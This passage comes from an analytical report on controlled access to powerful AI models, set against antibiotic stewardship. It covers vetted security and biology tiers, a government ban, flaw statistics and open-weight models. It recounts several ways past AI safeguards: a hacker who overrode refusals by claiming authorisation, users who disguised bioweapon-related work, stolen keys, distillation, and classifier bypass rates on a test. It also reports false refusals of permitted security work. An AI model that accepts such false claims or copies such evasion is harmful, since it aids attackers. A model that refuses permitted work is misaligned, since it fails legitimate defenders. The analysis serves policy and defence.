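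That volume is small only if doctors can identify these patients. Imagine 1,000 seriously ill people, 100 of whom have a carbapenem-resistant infection. Without a test, doctors trying to save all 100 would need 1,000 courses. A test that detects 90% of resistant infections and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others would cut this to 135 courses, although it would miss ten patients. Better diagnosis therefore helps both to treat patients and to limit resistance, provided the result arrives in time. Without a test, doctors have to choose between more deaths now and more resistance later.

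The Center for Global Development's *Balancing Access with Stewardship* proposes strict controls on Reserve drugs and looser ones on Access drugs. This makes sense where many people can get care only from pharmacies, because the looser rules would apply to the drugs that treat most childhood pneumonia, such as amoxicillin. People would probably still use amoxicillin needlessly, but a shortage of it does more harm than a shortage of any single Reserve drug.

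### Paying a fixed subscription

Strict control of Reserve drugs makes the commercial problem worse. A company that charges a price $p$ for each course, spends $k$ to make it and sells $q$ courses a year earns

$$(p-k)q$$

Each course that stewardship prevents costs the company its margin, $p-k$. If keeping a drug on the market costs £10 million a year and doctors give it to 1,000 patients a year, the company needs a margin of £10,000 per course to break even. If more careful doctors treat only 500, it needs £20,000. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

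Under a subscription, a health service pays a fixed sum $F$ each year however much of the drug it uses, so the company earns $F-kq$. The company no longer gains by promoting the drug or loses money when doctors hold it back. In 2022 the NHS in England began a trial with two Reserve drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, paying up to £10 million a year for each. According to Marshall, a subscription model will start in 2027.

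A subscription creates new problems too. The company now loses $k$ on every extra course, so the contract must require it to keep supplying the drug. Hospitals no longer save money by using less, so they still need approval rules or review. $F$ is also hard to set, because much of a last-resort drug's value comes from having it available for an outbreak that may never happen.

A British subscription doesn't by itself supply a drug to patients in Kenya. To reach them, a company has to register the drug there, or let others make and sell it at a price that patients or their government can afford. In 2022 Shionogi, the maker of cefiderocol, signed an agreement with GARDP and the Clinton Health Access Initiative to bring the drug to as many as 135 countries. CIDRAP News (2025) reported that three years later, GARDP and WHO were still working out which countries needed it most and what was preventing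 access.

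## Vetted access to AI models for security and biology work

The companies that make the strongest AI models also decide who may use the models' full abilities. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each set up tiered access for security work. Customers who pass a check on their identity and purpose get a model that refuses fewer risky requests. OpenAI has similar programmes for biology.

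### One blocked request

Suppose a nurse opens an email attachment and her computer starts to behave oddly. The hospital's security engineer finds an unfamiliar program on it and asks Claude to take the program apart and explain how it spreads. The engineer wants to stop the program, but a criminal who wanted to improve it could send the same request.

A safeguard classifier checks the request first. According to an early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says these safeguards are conservative and "block most cyber work".

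The system may block the request outright or pass it to a weaker model, which may still give the engineer an answer, though a less capable one. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some high-risk security and biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. OpenAI says its systems can also block, slow or reroute a request, and that the model itself sometimes declines to help.

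If the engineer can't get the work done, the hospital can apply for vetted access. An administrator gives Anthropic the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, proves their own identity, describes what the security team does, and attests that the hospital has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The administrator then switches on access for the engineer, who sends the same request again. Because Anthropic now knows who is asking, the classifier applies looser rules and Claude analyses the program. Anthropic normally keeps the conversation to check for misuse.

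### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic's programme grew out of a much smaller one. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

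Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing it gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The organisations were to use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

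The first 50 or so organisations were very few for the size of the task. On 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It also expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so each month of delay shortened the defenders' head start. But it would not open the model to everyone, because it had not built strong and precise enough safeguards and, to its knowledge, neither had any other developer.

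A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos models. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Axios that the launch settings were deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate security work.

By then Anthropic was also running the original Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It merged the two programs on 6 October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The merged program kept the name Cyber Verification Program and has three tiers. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for current models.

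### The rules of the Cyber Verification Program

All three tiers include Mythos, and they differ in what the classifiers let through. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set these limits:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
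| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must also provide evidence of their profession. A company's own testing team must show that its employer has a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a scheme that has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. A testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report or client reference.

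These documents show that an applicant does security work for a living, but not that any particular test is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it must largely rely on their word.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test such systems and must list the work they can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most operators only defend their systems, which the lowest tier already allows.

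Other rules guard against stolen access, which matters because outsiders obtained unauthorised use of Mythos in 2026. Programs that use Claude identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Defense Access users may only use keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use API keys at all. If a company replaces its key every seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. A permanent key would keep working until somebody noticed the theft. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also run background checks on staff and use devices that the organisation controls. If one of these organisations exceeds its limit on users, everyone there loses access until it is back within the limit.

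Anthropic requires everyone enrolled to let it retain data, except organisations that already have an exemption. It plans to let some organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Retention is a risk for a security team because its requests may describe unrepaired flaws in its own systems. But without records, Anthropic would find it hard to discover that an approved user was lying.

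Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent research on flaws. A firm that wants to use Claude for customers needs separate approval for each service or product. Its staff may run the model and give customers finished reports, or it may build a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests.

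Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this. A malicious user who talks to the model directly can steer it towards an attack, while one who receives only a suggested patch has much less to work with. The distinction is sensible, but a patch also reveals where the flaw was, which would help a criminal who could scan someone else's code. The supplier of such a product therefore has to check that customers scan only code they are entitled to scan.

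Anthropic bans some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, and election interference. It also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule stops only people who admit what they are planning.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time at its sole discretion, and can remove an organisation for serving customers without approval. Applicants it turns down may apply again after seven days. According to the early October version of the rules, Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm can therefore be turned down because of where it operates or who its clients are.

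### OpenAI's security and biology programmes

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* that it would begin vetting security users. The programme started with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to permit more security work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

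OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. According to OpenAI, it has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, and only organisations can apply for Red. Red members can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat their lowest tiers differently. Anthropic gives Defense Access users its most capable models and relies on classifiers to block offensive work. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users, who must choose between those models and an older one with fewer refusals, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's approach depends less on classifiers, but an independent researcher may be defending systems with a weaker model than a Red Team firm uses to attack them.

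OpenAI makes individuals more responsible for account security. They must sign in with a passkey or a security key, and at least one has to be a physical key whose secret code nobody can copy. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. The normal rules also apply until a user switches on the looser safeguards for a request, so they still cover an approved engineer writing an ordinary program. Daybreak is for internal use only, and a separate partner programme covers work for customers.

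OpenAI also has more than one level of access for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its general models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and public health. Organisations that need its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

An applicant for the general programme must prove its identity and describe research that fits its institution's mission. A cancer institute that asked for help with plant viruses, for example, would presumably have to explain why. The institution must also help control access itself. The terms require it to have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who oversees access, and to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A false statement on the form is a breach of contract, for which OpenAI can end access without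 a refund.

These duties make sense because a laboratory's managers can see what its scientists do, and OpenAI can't. The duties are much less effective if the managers share a scientist's harmful purpose. At Anthropic, approval for security work leaves the ordinary biology safeguards in place in every tier.

### The US government steps in

In June 2026 the US government overruled both companies on who could use their newest models. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order on federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished working out the process.

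On 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The government cited an alleged method of bypassing the models' safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, and said this was the only way to comply.

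Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 of these customers, and OpenAI did not name them. O'Brien (2026) reports these details in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

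So the government had restored the more dangerous model before the safer one. That could be reasonable if officials doubted the safeguards, because it is easier to check a short list of users than to prove that nobody among millions can get past a classifier. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the ban. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk beyond those of other public models.

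The decision is harder to judge because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had raised ethical objections to military uses of AI and was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) called the order a major escalation. Officials may have acted purely on security grounds, but they had published no criteria that an outsider could check. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

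OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default, and so far it hasn't for ordinary use. By October Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 to the general public, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among its standard models. The government still helps decide who gets Specialized Access.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic has published more results than OpenAI, mostly counts of flaws. In a survey, some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, more than 33,000 of them critical or high in severity. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Claims Journal reports that the company believes the true impact is at least five times higher because the survey reached a limited number of partners. But scaling up the survey results would overstate the impact if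 the partners who used the model most were also the most likely to answer.

Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, and unpatched flaws remain dangerous. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes a check by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings in a separate dataset. Of these, 2,736 had reached its public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, which is 0.8% of all the findings and 7% of those in the ledger. The ledger may be missing some repairs, but the backlog is clearly large.

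Attackers have so far used few of these flaws. Garrity found that they had exploited 2 of 300 discovered by Anthropic or its partners. In a wider VulnCheck count, they had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. If that rate held for the 129,000, attackers would only ever have exploited around 1,700 of them. The programme's benefit depends on whether defenders repaired those particular flaws in time, which can't be determined from a total. When announcing its Cyber Mission, a wider effort to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

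There is also no comparison group. Large technology companies and banks already employ skilled security teams and could have used the public models, so they would have found some of the 129,000 flaws without Mythos.

### False refusals and waiting times

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, to test whether its tiers block what they should. Todd reports that the public model's safeguards stopped every attack at the first request, while Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

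Defense Access let through four of 50 attempts, or 8%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of avoiding a block, someone who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of getting at least one through. Monitoring matters as much as blocking, because Anthropic might well notice the failed attempts and remove the account.

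The result means that under Red Team Access, the classifier gives almost no protection against this kind of attack. This is deliberate, since these users are supposed to simulate attacks. The worst actions, such as deploying ransomware, are still blocked in real time. For everything else, safety depends on vetting users well and detecting misuse afterwards.

The test does not measure false refusals, because every scenario in it was an attack. A classifier that blocked all requests about security would have got a perfect score for the public model. Both companies acknowledge that false refusals occur, even for approved users, but neither has published a rate. Anthropic warns members that they may be blocked from doing work their tier allows, and OpenAI asks customers to report clearly defensive requests that its systems block.

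Only target waiting times are known. In early October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for Mythos. Even two days is a long wait for a hospital with malware spreading through its systems, so organisations need to apply before they have an emergency.

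Approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed an undisclosed number of individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding an error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or tell applicants which check they failed.

### Users who lie about their purpose

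A person who wants to misuse a model has reason to describe the work as legitimate. Claude has accepted a criminal's false claim to be doing authorised security testing. Vetting makes such a lie riskier because the liar has to attach a verified name to it, but someone with a real job and certificate can still misdescribe a particular task.

Developers also look for misuse after the fact. Anthropic's researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Davison, 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse.

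The report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have helped develop biological weapons. Some of it may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities such as spreading more easily. Users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, as McPhillips writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In at least one case, they wanted help making a virus more harmful, WDBO reported. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

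These cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. Scientists also alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become, and a researcher in a blocked country has a reason to hide their location even if the research is harmless. The deception is still a good reason to close an account, because a developer has little to judge users by except what they tell it. Anthropic chose which cases to describe, and we can't infer from five detected attempts how many it missed.

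### Outcomes that nobody has published

Neither company has published how many people and organisations applied for vetted access, how many it turned down, or how long applicants waited. Without the number of refusals, we can't tell whether the checks exclude many legitimate defenders or hardly anyone. We also don't know what share of approved users later misused their access. A low rate would support letting more people in, while a high one would suggest that it is too easy to pass an identity check and provide a plausible job description.

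Nobody has measured what people do after a refusal either. Some probably give up, and others turn to a less restricted model, such as an open-weight one. Above all, nobody has estimated how many attacks the programmes prevented. That would be hard to do, but researchers could compare the number of successful break-ins at organisations that received Mythos in April with the number at similar organisations that had to wait until October. There are no published results on the useful research the biology programmes enabled or the harm they prevented.

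### Choosing winners in the security industry

Security companies now compete on which AI models they can use, as well as on staff, data and equipment, so Anthropic and OpenAI influence who succeeds. Axios called the two AI companies "kingmakers" in June and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the first day. Smaller competitors without an invitation could not do comparable work until the new tiers opened in October.

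The developers also gain, because selective access lets them sell a model that would be too dangerous to release openly. Both were considering stock market listings at the time. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. A developer earns money from each customer it approves, but it also has strong reasons to be careful, since an attack by an approved customer could damage its reputation and bring another government ban.

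Both companies reply that they restrict access for safety and want to widen it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced tools should be widely available to defenders, with more access for those who earn more trust. OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee admission. It has promised $10 million in credits for defensive work, and Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

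The October reform addresses much of the complaint for ordinary defensive work, because any security team or independent researcher can now apply under written rules. It does less for companies that sell security products. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code since August. Outside firms need Anthropic's permission to offer a rival service built on the same model, and they can't yet apply to offer one in which customers write their own requests. The restriction has a safety purpose, but Anthropic also competes with the firms it restricts. It suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind, but for now Anthropic still decides which firms may build on its models.

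## AI capabilities outside the gate: leaked access and open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI can check only the people who apply to them. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations, a handful of people in a private online forum started using it without permission. Others use stolen keys, and anyone can download an open-weight model without applying.

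### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, relying on documents and one unnamed source. The group met in a Discord chat channel where members collect information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), so there is little doubt that they had access to the model. An employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped them. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group still had access when the Bloomberg story appeared and reportedly had not used it for cyberattacks. The members described themselves as curious, which outsiders can't easily check.

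At the time, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. In August, it described what appears from the dates to be the same incident in its Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers from its own models. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained an API key and used it for more than their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model's weights or any customer data.

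David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even if each of 5,000 people had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is over 99%. Lindner also thought China must already have the model, but that was a guess. The leak came through a supplier rather than an approved company, so stricter vetting of those companies would not have prevented it. Faster detection would have helped more, since Anthropic learned of the access from a tip.

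There had been a much larger gap among Anthropic's contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with Claude models while the biology classifiers were off. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic now thinks someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Nobody noticed the gap because the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled their logging.

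Anthropic later had the transcripts searched by a model, which marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the 11 months, although the search could have missed something. Anthropic said finding this gap made it think similar gaps were more likely than it had believed.

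### Stolen keys and copied answers

Someone who passes a developer's checks can resell the account or lose control of it. The developer then sees requests under a verified name without knowing who is sending them. Anthropic's September report on misuse described criminals, suspected of links to the data theft and extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Defense Access keys must now expire after seven days, and a key with that limit would have worked for at most one of those weeks.

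Keeping records of requests also helps. Anthropic caught several attacks that used compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company might collect thousands of Claude's solutions to programming problems and train its own model to imitate them. Anthropic calls this an attack when a company does it systematically and without permission, evading controls such as regional restrictions. The new model may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the weights, those abilities become available to everyone.

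Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in the rival model's coding, cyber-offence or biology. Spread over 100 accounts, that is 100 transcripts each, which could easily pass for normal use. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview could have collected 10,000 in two weeks at about 700 a day. There is no evidence that they did, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report, considers distillation by far the most worrying possible use of that access.

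Anthropic shows users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text to make copying harder. It tested this by training other models on its transcripts. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic admits that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

Closing these routes makes stealing the weights more attractive, because a thief who has them needs no account and faces no classifier. Anthropic designed its security to stop criminals and corporate spies, but says that neither it nor any other leading developer can reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

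### How far open-weight models lag behind

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how long the best open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

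One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. In the other main test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps completed.

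| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None, below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the gap as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro lags. V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the best of its time. Two models are also weak evidence that the gap is shrinking.

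The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only where V4-Pro can do the job at all, since they may all get stuck at the same step.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the step count doesn't distinguish between the two. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

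The same gap in months can also mean a small or a large difference in capability. If closed models improve slowly for a year, an open-weight model four months behind is almost as good as the best. If closed models have just made a sudden jump, a model four months behind may be far worse. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and the institute warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

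If the same gap did apply to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. In August, ai.rud.is judged GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5 but gave no test results. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, another Chinese model, once its developer released the weights.

### Why nobody can withdraw a released model

When the US government objected to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could switch both off for everyone. The publisher of GLM-5.2 could delete its own download page, but people who already had the file could keep running it and sharing it. The publisher also can't ban users, watch for attacks or add a better classifier on copies running on other people's computers.

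Users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and may not need to. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks but answered after a few repeated attempts. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, they can only warn people about it.

The same permanence also benefits honest users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so details of unpatched flaws in its systems never reach an outside company. Nobody can change the model without warning, cut off access by mistake or reject the hospital's application. Defenders whom the vetting programmes turn away can therefore use open-weight models, as can attackers. AISI also uses open-weight models for some of its safety research.

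### The case that gating is futile

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, argues that the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited his CV on a computer he was using for attacks, and he often gave the models only vague instructions. The two models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past these by insisting that he had permission for the work. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine.

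Nobody has tested that last claim by repeating the attacks with Qwen. Even if it is right, it concerns ordinary break-ins that no longer need the best models. Uren acknowledges that open-weight models can't yet run a whole campaign on request and mainly speed up the work of experts. The hacker had ordinary accounts and only said he was authorised. His success is strong evidence against believing whatever users say, but weaker evidence against verifying their identity before giving them a much more capable model.

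The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the spread of AI is harder to stop than that of nuclear weapons. Governments could slow nuclear proliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to track. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and competitors can catch up within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish, and it would have to keep tightening these rules as training became cheaper. The essay compares this with American controls on encryption software, which would have hampered online banking and shopping, and which courts and officials eventually rolled back.

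Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defenses. They want security experts to use AI to test hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. As a precedent, they cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

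The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a person usually still needs skill to turn a crash reported by a fuzzer into an attack. The hacker in Uren's example lacked much of that skill, and the models supplied it.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting a model can help briefly. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided work they recommend. This weakness makes a delay more valuable, because slow defenders need more time to prepare.

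### What defenders did with the time

The best argument for gating is therefore that defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to repair their software. A delay without repairs achieves very little, and faster repair can do more good than a longer delay. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 dangerous flaws and repairs 100 a month. After a four-month head start, 600 remain, and after seven months, 300. If it repairs 200 a month, only 200 remain after four months.

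By 21 April, Mozilla had used the time to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with an early version of Mythos, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. Many other suppliers seem to have been slower, since Anthropic's public ledger listed few of its findings as fixed.

Many defenders also started late. If open-weight models needed four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, the first 50 or so organisations had that whole period. The 150 that joined on 2 June had two to five months. Security teams that had to wait for the new tiers on 6 October had a month at most, and possibly nothing. Until then, they had only weaker or more restricted models. Admitting more defenders in the spring would have given them more time, but more people could then have leaked the access.

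### Government responses

Governments have mostly told organisations to prepare. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI for defence. This advice is sound whichever model an attacker uses, but a small hospital may lack the money or staff to follow it.

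American restrictions have mainly targeted closed models and chips. The June order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models but did not restrict the Chinese models that anyone could download. Export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers. Kapoor and Narayanan consider these controls modest and defensible, but doubt that they can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on 20 November 2026 about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models to replace them. This might make American companies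 less dependent on Chinese suppliers. It would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, and a strong American open-weight model could not be recalled either.

Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but also that all powerful models should undergo safety testing, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). His company competes with open-weight developers, so it would gain from rules that burdened them more. Still, testing before release makes particular sense for open-weight models, because no one can hold a model back once its weights are public.

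### Biology

AISI's estimate of four to seven months applies only to cyber tasks, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A developer might train a model heavily on code and hardly at all on virology, so the gap in biology could be much longer, or shorter.

A delay of a few months can give a software company time to repair a flaw and distribute the patch, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population usually takes longer. However, someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which could stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice.

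## Features of antibiotic control that could work for AI

Open-weight models may catch up within months, but until they do, developers have to decide who can use their strongest models. Several features of antibiotic control could help. Where each feature worked, it worked for a particular reason, so it should carry over to AI only if the same reason holds.

### Proposals for managing access

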